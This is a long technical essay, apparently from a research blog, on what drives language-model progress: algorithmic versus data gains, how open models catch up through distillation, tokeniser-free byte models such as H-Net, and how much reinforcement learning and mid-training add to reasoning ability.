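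When extrapolated to the amount of computation typical of notable models in 2023, these changes accounted for a total gain of 3,360-fold over LSTMs. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the switch to transformers and the move to the Chinchilla scaling law, which corrected an earlier rule that had led developers to build models too large for the amount of text they trained on. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* draws on these results and adds that, apart from this one mistake, developers had kept their training settings close to the best values all along.

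It is debatable whether the second change counts as a better algorithm or as more data, since it meant training smaller models on more text. The estimate for 2023 is also a long extrapolation. The largest network Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, and they assume that the trend continues over a further increase in computation of about 100,000-fold. They left improvements in data out of the total because they judged the published estimates, of up to threefold, too uncertain.

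Every model in Patel's experiment used GPT-2's tokeniser and read at most 2,048 tokens at a time, so the results exclude any gains from better tokenisers or methods for handling long documents. The corpora contained no examples commissioned from human experts, and the researchers did not test methods of generating synthetic text. The experiment also did not include reinforcement learning, to which they attribute many of the gains of the past two years. They tuned the recipes only to a limited extent, and think the true uncertainty in the model multipliers is larger than their error bars show.

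### Faster estimates, and what "algorithmic" means

Estimates of progress based on real models are much higher than 1.57-fold a year. Anson Ho collects them in an essay published by the research organisation Epoch AI. He defines software progress as the fall in the training computation needed to reach a given level of capability, whether from better algorithms or better data. Most of the estimates come from fitting a curve to the release dates, training computation and test results of published models.

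*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier paper by Ho and others, puts pre-training progress at about threefold a year. It credits the transformer with only about a fifth of the gains over nine years, much less than Gundlach and colleagues do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrive at about sixfold. They combined results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model, S, and assumed that it grows with the logarithm of the training computation F:

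S = k log F + b

Here k is the return on extra computation and b is the quality of everything else. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within the same family, since these share a recipe. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of

e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

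The answer is very sensitive to k. The factor is 4 with the Llama 2 family alone and 20 with the Llama 3.1 family alone.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in the computation needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Patel's experiment, recipe and corpus together | 1.57-fold | 1.49 to 1.65 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Ho's own best guess in the Epoch AI essay, with post-training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

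The ranges aren't strictly comparable, because the first is one standard deviation, the last is a personal 80% interval, and the other two are statistical intervals of other kinds. Patel's figure is the lowest, probably because it comes from small models on easy tests and excludes everything after pre-training.

None of the higher figures separates data from algorithms. Ho and colleagues call their estimate algorithmic progress, but they define a recipe as "algorithms and data", so better text raises b just as a better network does. Ho now thinks the phrase is misleading, and that most of the progress may have come from data. For example, at tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years after GPT-2, would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, yet the two designs look fairly similar.

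Ho thinks the strongest case for data comes from the researcher Beren Millidge, who points to synthetic text and distillation. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the original model's ability with 3% of the training computation. Better data would also explain why models kept improving during a year when training computation grew little, which innovations that help only at scale can't explain. But Ho doubts that the effect of better data is large enough, since some studies left out distilled models and still found very fast progress.

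Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, appears to take the opposite view from Patel. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay he published on 4 December, Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities over the past few years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the most capable at the time.

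*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) is about whether laboratories should use pre-training loss to limit how fast they advance. Kaplan's claim about algorithms addresses the narrower question of why training computation has become a poor guide to what a model can do. In a contrast between algorithmic progress and computation, better data naturally counts as algorithmic. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* uses "algorithmic progress" in this way, to cover algorithms, data quality and training techniques. *My picture of the present in AI*, however, attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of progress to algorithms and lists spending on data separately.

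The broad meaning fits Kaplan's argument better, and on that reading he and Patel don't disagree. The figures Anthropic released aren't evidence for the narrow meaning either. Its models' pre-training loss fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, but a cleaner corpus or a better architecture could have caused the drop. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had the same loss, while their scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index rose from 130 to 140.5, so that improvement came from later stages of training.

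A low count of operations can also leave out computation spent on data. Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource, partly because developers need it to produce synthetic data. If a large model writes the training text for a smaller one, the usual count for the smaller model excludes the large model's computation, so the saving looks like the result of better software. It is not public whether Anthropic counts this way. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) says the 10^26 figure does include reinforcement learning. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" allows for the largest Claude models having used more. He guesses that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from one of them.

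### How open models catch up

Patel gives another argument for the importance of data in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He cites an Epoch estimate that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by only four months. A follower can collect a closed model's answers through its public interface and train on them, but it can't get the training settings or small architectural improvements that way. If those were driving progress, Patel argues, followers would find it harder to catch up than they do.

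A short lag behind the leader is weaker evidence than it looks. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r every year, it falls by a factor of r^(1/3) in four months, which is 1.4 when r is 3 and 2.2 when r is 10. A follower who waits four months can therefore match the leader with that much less computation, as long as the improvements spread. The calculation is the same whether the improvements are in data or in algorithms. Ho uses this reasoning to explain how DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, within months, though he thinks distillation probably helped.

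Algorithms can spread without anyone copying a model's answers. Some developers publish their methods in detail, as the Olmo team did, and researchers change employers or discover the same methods independently. Ho also cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who argues that distillation is only part of the reason Chinese models have kept up with American ones.

The gap may also be wider than four months. A follower that trains for popular benchmarks will look closer to the leader than it is in everyday use. The leaders also hold models back from release. In September 2026 Anthropic had an internal model that scored 181.8 on the company's index, while Fable 5.2, still its strongest public model in early December, scored 179.4. Measured against internal models, followers would be at least a couple of months further behind. This is partly consistent with Patel's view, because followers can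 copy answers only from public models.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, measures how quickly the cost of matching an existing model falls. The median estimate is 16-fold a year, and the author's overall guess for the following year is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. If catching up really is that much faster than progress at the frontier, followers are getting something from the leaders, and distillation is an obvious candidate. But a commenter on the LessWrong version objects that two models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, account for most of the result. Their developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with a lot of computation, which made the models cheap to match. The commenter expects that excluding these two would bring the estimate down to roughly the level of earlier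 ones.

Even if followers relied entirely on distillation, that wouldn't tell us how the leaders got ahead. A model's answers reflect everything that made it good, including its learning algorithm. Kim and colleagues distilled a group of eight models into one small model. The small model's gain came from averaging, a change in method that used no new text. Someone who saw only that model and its training text, part of which the group had written, might credit the gain to better data.

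So the speed of catching up is good evidence that developers can pass on much of a model's ability as data, but it does little to show that the ability originally came from data.

### Better data without a better learner

If better data did supply most of the gains, models could have improved a great deal without becoming more sample-efficient. Sample efficiency compares learners on the same range of examples, and a new corpus changes the examples. Suppose a model learns a card game from web pages, eleven in twelve of which are advertisements. Deleting the advertisements would cut the number of pages it needs to a twelfth, but it would still need the same number of example hands.

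Adding text can have a similar effect. A model that fails at tax law may succeed once its developers pay accountants to write thousands of worked examples. Its scores rise because its training distribution now covers tax law. It may still need just as many examples for the next subject.

The recipe multiplier is closer to a measure of sample efficiency, because it compares different learners on the same text. But it measures the reduction in computation, which is larger than the reduction in text. Computation depends on both model size and the amount of text, and the best model size grows roughly in proportion to the text, so a 3.7-fold reduction in computation means about √3.7, or 1.9, times fewer tokens. At a rate of 1.9-fold every six years, closing a thousandfold data gap would take more than sixty years. The true rate may be higher, since Patel's experiment misses gains that appear only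 at scale, but it would have to be many times higher to matter much within a decade.

Better data can still make a model a faster learner. A varied corpus gives it a better prior, so it may need fewer examples to learn a new task, just as experienced card players need fewer to learn a new card game. Patel's experiment can't show whether this happened, because OLMES measures how well a model answers questions, not how quickly it learns.

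The gains from better filtering will also run out at some point. Most of the corpora in the experiment were selected from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and developers can discard its worst pages only so many times. The researchers regard the value of synthetic text as the main open question about the future of pre-training. The closest evidence so far is the experiment by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in which synthetic documents only partly made up for the lack of more real text.

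## Whether tokenisation limits learning

Patel's multipliers leave out any gains from better tokenisers. Gu suspects that tokenisation is one reason models need so much data. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tested models without tokenisers. On English text, the best of these did slightly better than tokenised models, and the simpler ones did worse.

### How byte-pair encoding cuts text

Most tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, described in *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (Limisiewicz, Pagnoni et al., 2026). It starts from single bytes, which are eight bits each. An English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character takes three. The procedure then repeatedly merges the most common adjacent pair in a sample of text into a new token, until the list of tokens reaches a chosen size. Meta's Llama 3 tokeniser has about 128,000 tokens and averages 4.57 bytes per token on English text.

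Suppose the merges include, in this order, s+p, a+d, ad+e and sp+ade. The tokeniser then turns "spade" into one token. "Spade" becomes three ("S", "p" and "ade"), because the first merge only applies to a lowercase s. The typo "sapde" becomes five single letters. The model receives only the tokens' ID numbers, which don't show that these spellings are related or that "spade" has five letters.

Numbers have the same problem. If "2026" is common in the sample, it may become one token, while "1326" becomes "1", "3" and "26". To add the two, the model must have learned which digits "2026" contains and which column each belongs in.

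Developers accept this because tokenisation shortens the model's input. For example, 8,192 bytes of English become only about 1,800 tokens. Transformers compare each position with the others, and the computation this takes grows with the square of the input's length.

### Gu's argument

Gu compares tokenisation to the features that researchers once designed by hand, such as edge detectors for images and short word sequences for text. Deep learning replaced these with features that networks learn from raw data, but he thinks the manual design just moved to other parts of the pipeline. Developers fix the tokens before training, based on frequency rather than meaning, and the model can't revise them. Gu expects that a model would need less data if it formed its own abstractions and filtered out noise. It might, for instance, apply what it knows about "spade" to the misspelling "sapde".

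However, a tokeniser also gives the model a useful prior by grouping letters that belong together. A model that reads bytes has to learn these groupings. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (Maliyawala and Lisal, 2026) suggests that names may be easier to learn as whole tokens. Gu himself says it isn't clear whether better abstractions lead to data efficiency or the other way round.

### Models that group their own bytes

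Most byte models group bytes internally to reduce computation. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) divides these models into those that use fixed-length groups, those that set group boundaries using an outside rule or signal, and those that learn the boundaries.

Maliyawala and Lisal used fixed patches of four bytes:

1. A small network turns each byte into a vector and averages the four vectors in each patch.
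2. A large transformer reads the patch vectors, a sequence a quarter as long as the original.
3. A small transformer predicts the next patch one byte at a time, from the large transformer's summary of the earlier patches and the most recent bytes.

Fixed-length patches often split words. The Byte Latent Transformer avoids this by starting a new patch wherever the next byte is hard to predict, which is often at the start of a word.

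Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, introduced H-Net, which learns the boundaries along with everything else. A small encoder gives each byte a vector that reflects the text so far. A router then compares adjacent vectors, after a learned transformation of each, and computes the probability of a boundary:

p = ½(1 − cos θ)

Here θ is the angle between the two transformed vectors, so p is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they point in opposite directions. A new chunk starts wherever p is at least ½. Only the vectors at these boundaries go on to the main network, which contains most of the parameters and works like an ordinary language model. A decoder then spreads the main network's outputs back over the bytes and predicts the next byte.

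The difficulty is that a boundary is either there or not, so a small change to the weights usually has no effect that training could use. H-Net therefore blends each chunk's output z with the blended output of the chunk before it:

new blend = p × z + (1 − p) × previous blend

An uncertain boundary now has a partial effect, which training can strengthen or weaken. The main network can be another H-Net, which gives two levels of chunks. On English text, the first level placed boundaries mostly at spaces and the first letters of words, and the second sometimes kept phrases like "such as" together.

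H-Net's developers still choose one setting by hand, the average chunk length that a training penalty pushes the model towards. Dang, Nakagawa and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model*, raise this target gradually during training, but they still have to choose its starting and final values.

### Removing the tokeniser

Researchers usually compare these models by bits per byte, where lower is better. This is the model's total loss on a text, measured in bits, divided by the text's length in bytes.

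Lee, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling*, trained ordinary transformers on either ungrouped bytes or Llama 2's tokens. The byte models needed 7.9 times as much computation to reach 1.0 bits per byte, but only 2.3 times as much to reach 0.8. The trend suggests that they would catch up at about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, far fewer than a frontier training run uses. These results are for models that read from left to right. For models that fill in masked text in any order, the same extrapolation puts the catch-up point at 4.2 × 10^26 operations.

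Comparing models by amount of text is more relevant to sample efficiency. With the same amount of text, the left-to-right byte and tokenised models were about equal, and the byte models were often ahead in the larger runs. The tokeniser therefore saved computation but little or no data. The byte model did slightly worse on tests, averaging 44.2% across seven of them, compared with 46.2% for a tokenised model with the same number of parameters and the same amount of text.

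The byte models also seem to learn something like tokens by themselves. If we pick one byte that starts a Llama 2 token and one that doesn't, the model's prediction is less certain for the first in 83% of cases.

### How much text a token should hold

The Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter takes no account of how much text each token contains. Limisiewicz and colleagues therefore trained 988 Byte Latent Transformers with average patches of 1 to 12 bytes. If N is the number of parameters, B the bytes of training text and T the bytes per patch, the computation is roughly

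C ≈ 6 × N × B/T

They found that the best ratio of text to parameters, B/N, stayed near 60 bytes per parameter whatever the patch length. This is 60 tokens per parameter if each token is one byte, but only 13 with Llama 3's tokeniser. If T, the number of bytes per token, doubles, the same computation can train a model with √2 times as many parameters on √2 times as much text. A developer who switched to much longer tokens but kept to 20 tokens per parameter would train too small a model on too much text.

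The best patch length fell from 3.7 bytes at 10^20 operations to 3.3 at 2 × 10^21. Conventional tokenisers followed the same trend. At 10^19 operations, models that read single characters had 19% more bits per byte than models with Llama 3's tokeniser, but at 2 × 10^21 they had only 6.5% more.

When extended to 10^25 operations, the fitted formula for Byte Latent Transformers gives a best token length of about 2.4 bytes, and the one for conventional tokenisers gives about one byte, which would mean having no tokeniser. Neither number is reliable after a 5,000-fold extrapolation, but both suggest that larger runs favour shorter tokens. With shorter tokens, the finished model needs more computation to run.

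### H-Net's data saving

In tests on human DNA, Hwang and colleagues report that H-Net needed 3.6 times less data than the models it was compared with. Those models had no tokeniser either and read one DNA letter at a time, so the result shows the value of grouping letters, not of replacing byte-pair encoding. H-Net also had about twice as many parameters as those models. DNA is a favourable case for learned units because conventional tokenisers break up meaningful sequences such as codons, according to *dnaHNet* (Shah, Li and colleagues, 2026).

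The table compares the two-level H-Net with tokenised transformers on text and code, and a one-level H-Net with an untokenised transformer on DNA. For text and code, the H-Nets used about the same data and computation as the transformers.

| Training data | Rival's input | Rival's bits | H-Net's bits | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | GPT-2 tokens | 0.730 per byte | 0.715 per byte | 2.1% |
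| Chinese | Llama 3 tokens | 0.740 per byte | 0.703 per byte | 5.0% |
| Code | Llama 3 tokens | 0.338 per byte | 0.316 per byte | 6.4% |
| DNA | Single DNA letters | 1.469 per letter | 1.436 per letter | 2.3% |

On code, a version of H-Net that split its input at spaces and similar characters did as well as the version that learned where to split.

Hwang and colleagues do not report how much data H-Net saves on English, but we can estimate it. At a similar budget, Limisiewicz and colleagues' tokenised models needed about twice the computation to lower their bits per byte by 2%. Doubling the computation means using about 1.4 times as much text, because the best model size also grows. H-Net's saving on English is therefore probably closer to 1.4-fold than to 3.6-fold. This estimate is rough because the two groups used different text. In *H-Nets*, a post from his research group, Goomba Lab,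 Gu expects the advantage to hold at larger scales but says the team did not run formal scaling-law experiments.

### A matched pair

Maliyawala and Lisal compared a byte model with a tokenised model that had a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens. Each had about 350 million parameters and was trained on the same 10 billion bytes in the same order. The byte model's final loss, in bits per byte, was 4.9% higher on ordinary text, 6.1% higher on mathematics and 9.3% higher on code.

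Results on other tests were mixed. After extra training on tasks such as counting and reversing letters, the byte model got 53.7% right and the tokenised model 40.0%. The tokenised model recalled more facts, 16.5% against 7.0%, and did better on three of the six multiple-choice comparisons. The other five of the ten comparisons showed no significant difference.

This contradicts H-Net less than it seems to, because fixed patches are the crudest way to group bytes. When Hwang and colleagues gave H-Net fixed chunks, it also lost to the tokenised transformer, by about 3%. The byte model in the pair was also still catching up, though more slowly, with its deficit falling from 0.113 bits per byte after 2 billion bytes to 0.048 after 10 billion. It was trained on only 28 bytes per parameter, less than half of what Limisiewicz and colleagues recommend.

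The two models also started with different ranges of random values for their token or byte representations. Stern and colleagues improved perplexity by 9.0% with a change of this kind, so this difference may explain part of the gap, but a single run of each model is not enough to tell.

On code, the tokenised model performed better when both models had the same preceding text, but the byte model performed better when each used all the context it could. The tokenised model's context was limited to 512 tokens, which hold only about 900 bytes of code.

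### Why bits per byte is not neutral

Researchers adopted bits per byte because loss per token is unfair to tokenisers that pack more text into each token. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, show that the new measure still favours some tokenisers:

bits per byte = (tokens per byte) × (bits per token)

An untrained model gives each of the V tokens in its vocabulary the same probability, so it needs log₂ V bits per token. A larger vocabulary splits the same text into fewer tokens but requires more bits for each. These two effects do not cancel, so vocabulary size affects a model's score even before training. On English web text, untrained models score best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens.

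In the matched pair, the byte model needs log₂ 256 = 8 bits per byte before training. The tokenised model has 8,000 tokens, so it needs log₂ 8,000 ≈ 13.0 bits per token, or about 3.8 bits per byte at an average of 3.4 bytes per token. It starts 4.2 bits per byte ahead because its tokeniser already encodes which strings are common. Training shrank the gap to 0.048 bits, but nobody knows how much of that is left over from the head start.

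A model with lower bits per byte may not be more capable. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined 85 versions of one network, trained on the same documents with different tokenisers. The correlation between bits per byte and test scores ranged from +0.02 to −0.30 across four benchmarks, so bits per byte explained less than a tenth of the variation at most. Part of the reason is that bits per byte also depends on how well a model predicts the form of an answer, whereas a multiple-choice test counts only which option it picks. The test scores were also noisy, which would weaken any correlation.

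This affects some of the earlier comparisons more than others. The Byte Latent Transformers all predict bytes, so they start from the same 8 bits, and the results on patch length and on 60 bytes per parameter are fairly reliable. Small differences between conventional tokenisers are less reliable. H-Net's lead on English can't come from a head start, because it began well behind. The byte models' deficits in the other two studies may be partly due to the tokenisers' head start, particularly in short runs. Patel's multipliers are unaffected, since he used test scores and a single tokeniser.

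### Beside the gains from data

A two-level H-Net averaged 55.5% on seven tests, the same as a tokenised transformer that used 1.6 times as much computation on the same text. By a rough comparison using test scores, that saving is much smaller than the 12.0-fold gain Patel found from better data between 2019 and 2025, and smaller than the 3.7-fold gain from better recipes. A 1.4-fold saving in text would reduce a thousandfold data gap to about 700-fold. Tokenisation therefore explains very little of the gap on English, though it may matter more for DNA and for languages that existing tokenisers handle badly.

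Tokenisation may matter more for OOD generalisation than for sample efficiency. Hwang and colleagues trained their models on ordinary text, then tested them on questions in capital letters. The tokenised transformer's accuracy fell from 58.0% to 43.0%, on a test where guessing gets 25%, while H-Net's only fell from 62.2% to 61.7%. A word in capitals is split into different tokens, which made the input much less familiar to the transformer. Developers could probably fix this failure by adding text in capitals to the training data, but they would have to anticipate each such change.

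## What mid-training and reinforcement learning add

Patel's experiment on pre-training left out reinforcement learning (RL), which clearly raises test scores. Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably. If RL only improves reliability, it can't do much for OOD generalisation, because a model that can't handle an unfamiliar task before RL still won't be able to afterwards.

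### One round of RL

Suppose a model attempts a mathematics problem eight times, and a program called a verifier compares each final answer with the correct one. The two correct attempts get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0. Subtracting the mean reward of 0.25 gives each success an advantage of +0.75 and each failure one of −0.25. The update makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely, in proportion to these advantages. The next round starts from the new weights. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, ran 200 rounds with 512 problems in each and 16 attempts at each problem, or about 1.6 million attempts.

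In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel describes RL as a way of manufacturing training data. The developer spends computation on attempts, the verifier picks out the good ones, and the model learns to predict them much as it learned to predict web text. The analogy leaves out the failed attempts, which also change the weights, but it shows why the model needs some chance of success to begin with. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures with probability

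1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

and any other group teaches the model nothing. With eight attempts, this is 90% if p is 25%, 8% if p is 1%, and 0.08% if p is 0.01%. Very easy problems are no better, since a p of 99% also gives 8%.

Patel thinks this is why developers buy so many expert demonstrations for each kind of job. Imitating them raises p far enough for RL to start. AlphaZero learned board games without demonstrations, but *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as impractical for language so far, because there are so many possible answers that an untrained model would almost never earn a reward.

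RL also gets little information from each attempt, because a pass or fail carries at most one bit, however many tokens the attempt took.

### Ability or reliability

Researchers usually test for new abilities by giving a model many attempts. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@128 is the chance that at least one of 128 does, both averaged over the problems in a test. For a single problem,

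pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

so a model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a pass@128 of 92% on it. The table shows how RL could raise one measure and lower the other on an imaginary test with two problems.

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 30% | 2% | 16% | 96% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. The RL-trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when each had hundreds of attempts. Problems that only the RL-trained model could solve made up at most 1% of two mathematics tests. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the original model solved all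 29. The change RL makes can also be very small. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites a finding that starting the base model's answer with a word such as "Alright" recovers much of the gain from RL.

Other researchers have found new abilities after RL. The ProRL paper, which introduced a recipe for unusually long RL runs, reported progress on puzzles that the base model could hardly do. Yuan and colleagues (2025) used RL to train a model to combine simple functions, and it then handled new combinations that the base model could not.

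The claim that RL creates nothing new can't be refuted if it is taken literally, because a language model gives every possible string some probability, so a base model would eventually produce any solution. But the number of attempts is what matters, since a model that solves a problem once in a million attempts has an ability that nobody can use in practice.

### A controlled test with word problems

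The dispute is hard to settle with commercial models because outsiders don't know what their pre-training covered. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) therefore generated all the training data themselves for *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. Their program creates a set of quantities, most of them calculated from others, and turns it into a word problem about, for example, animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They measure a problem's difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations it involves.

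The models had 100 million parameters and were trained on 10 billion tokens of problems and worked solutions, with 2 to 10 operations per problem. The test problems had up to 20 operations. An answer counted only if every step and the final number were right, which ruled out lucky guesses. With 128 attempts, the pre-trained model solved nearly all the problems with 2 to 10 operations, some of those with 11 to 14, and almost none with 15 to 20.

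The researchers then trained copies of this model with RL, each on about 200,000 problems from a different range of difficulty. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever training range they used. On harder problems, RL extended the model's ability if the training problems had 11 to 14 operations. Pass@128 rose by up to 42 points, and the gains reached problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were longer than any in training. Training on easier problems, or on problems with 17 to 20 operations, achieved much less because the reward soon stopped rising. Zhang and colleagues call the productive range the model's "edge of competence", where the model usually fails but succeeds often enough for groups of attempts to include both successes and failures.

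A second set of experiments tested transfer to a new context. Pre-training included zoo problems of every length, but for most models it included only the simplest school problems, those with two operations.

| School problems in pre-training | School problems' share of RL | Effect on school problems |
|---|---|---|
| None or 0.1%, two operations only | 50% | RL failed to transfer |
| 1%, two operations only | 50% | Large gains, even at 20 operations |
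| 1%, two operations only | 0 to 1% | Little transfer |
| 1%, two operations only | 10% | Pass@128 up by over 76 points |
| 0.1%, with 2 to 20 operations | None | Substantial transfer |

If a model had seen only very simple school problems in pre-training, they needed to make up about 1% of the pre-training data, and the model needed more of them during RL. If pre-training covered the full range of difficulty, about 0.1% was enough, and no school problems were needed during RL.

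One per cent here is about 100 million tokens. Nobody knows whether the share or the absolute amount matters. If the amount matters, a 10-trillion-token corpus would need only 0.001% of its text on a subject, but if the share matters, it would need 100 billion tokens, which few subjects have. Larger models may need less.

The third question was what mid-training adds. Zhang and colleagues gave the model worked solutions to problems mostly at the edge of its competence, followed by RL on similar problems, and divided a fixed amount of computation between the two. One RL problem costs as much as

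(5/3) × 6 × 2,048 = 20,480

tokens of mid-training. The model makes six attempts of up to 2,048 tokens, and each token costs more than in mid-training because the model has to write it, and a reference copy has to score it, before the update.

With the same total computation, mid-training followed by RL did 10.8% better than RL alone on the hardest problems. Spending a fifth of the computation on RL gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while spending four-fifths on it was best for those with 15 to 20. With larger computation budgets, RL alone had the best pass@128 on the hardest problems, so on that measure mid-training was mainly a way to save computation. Mid-training also had the advantage of worked solutions, which real projects have to pay for, while RL needed only the answers.

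Zhang and colleagues also tried rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers, which raised pass@1 on the hardest problems by 4 to 5%.

### How well this settles the dispute

Zhang and colleagues think the two sides tested tasks that pre-training covers to different degrees. Yang Yue's group used mathematics and coding problems, which pre-training covers heavily, leaving RL little to add. The studies that found new abilities used puzzles that are rare in pre-training data. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes this view as the current consensus.

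Results from larger models partly agree. Cheng and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems. On most tests where pass@1 rose, pass@1024 fell. But on BoxNet, a puzzle the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On a sample of 240 questions, 13% of the trained model's answers used an approach that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In one case, the base model always compared every pair of positions in a list, while the trained model usually ran a binary search.

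Agent tasks fit the explanation less well. Using tools over many turns is presumably rarer in web text than mathematics, so post-training should have more to add. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Zeng et al., 2026) compared 14 base models with their post-trained versions on three agent benchmarks. The researchers gave the base models a simple program for calling tools. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 base model solved over 85% of the tasks at least once in 128 attempts, while the post-trained version solved 56%. The base model overtook the post-trained version after about three attempts. Post-training raised the share of tasks that the model always solved from 0 to 26%, but it also raised the share it never solved from 12% to 44%.

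The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RL. The developers have not fully disclosed their training methods, which probably include imitation as well as RL, and Oh and colleagues switched off extended reasoning in the post-trained models. A modern "base model" may also have been trained on a lot of agent data, because the stages of training now overlap.

In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) looked for new abilities in twenty released RL models. Yang counted the problems that the RL-trained model could solve but its starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, then subtracted the problems where the reverse was true. The difference contributed at most 2.1 points of pass@1 on any of four physics and mathematics tests. Most of these starting models had already learned from the written reasoning of stronger models, so RL may have had less to add than it would to an ordinary base model.

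Most unfamiliar work also differs from word problems because it may require an operation that the model has never learned. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, even the hardest problem used only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, all of which the model had learned. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports an experiment with data structures in which some tasks required an additional skill. RL on basic skills gave only small gains on these harder tasks, while training directly on them gave much larger gains. Zhang and colleagues' experiment is therefore good evidence that RL can extend combinations of known skills, but it provides little evidence about how a model acquires a missing one.

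### Transfer to other tasks

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), Xi, Guo and colleagues trained two small Qwen models in one environment at a time and tested them in five, including an online shop, a text-based household and a crafting game. The models improved by 15 to 79 points in the environment they trained in, but their average change across the other four was between −3 and +7 points.

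Transfer within an environment was much better. Training only on easy shopping tasks raised the larger model's score on hard ones by 60 points. But after training in a grid world called BabyAI, the same model's shopping score fell from 29% to 10%. Training on a mixture of environments gave the best balance, which again suggests that developers expand a model's abilities mainly by broadening its training distribution.

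Transfer also depends on the model. When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma models on the same mathematics problems, the Qwen and Gemma scores moved in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics and coding. The researchers theorise that RL favours strategies that worked in training, in proportion to how much the base model already preferred them. On this theory, a model improves at a new task if the task calls for one of those strategies and gets worse if it calls for one that RL has suppressed.

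Gains from RL transfer mostly from open-ended tasks to checkable ones. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), RL on ordinary chat requests, with a second model judging the answers, improved performance in mathematics almost as much as RL on mathematics did. Improving open-ended answers required a judging model, and the gains were larger when the training requests were more open-ended. RL's success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that the same training will improve work with no definite answer.

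RL can also train a model to learn faster from its prompt. In *LatentGym*, Mittal, Castellani and colleagues (2026) gave models series of related games. In one series, the player has to guess a number from 1 to 1,000 in each of ten rounds, but the answer is always 137 or 793. A player who notices this can stop searching the whole range. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two older models sometimes failed to exploit even simple patterns like this. The researchers then used RL to reward a model for its results over a whole series, and the model improved on new patterns and on types of game it had not trained on.

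This bears more directly on sample efficiency than higher scores do, because the model learned to get more from each round. But these were short text games, and the model still doesn't retain the pattern after the series ends.

### Longer reasoning

RL also teaches models to write much longer chains of reasoning before they answer. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord tried to separate the improvement due to this extra length from the improvement at a given length. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that he assumed it was built on. For each test, he plotted the reasoning model's score against the number of tokens it used, then measured how far the older model fell below that line. This gap is the improvement from RL at equal length, and he attributed the rest to the extra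 tokens.

| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest level of the MATH benchmark | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (contest mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Anthropic's figures support Ord's assumption, since they show the same pre-training loss for both models. But his estimates cover only one pair of models, and they depend on how we classify the ability to reason at length. The newer model used up to 30 times as many tokens on MATH, and RL had trained it to use them productively. If we count reasoning at length as an ability, we should attribute the whole gain to RL.

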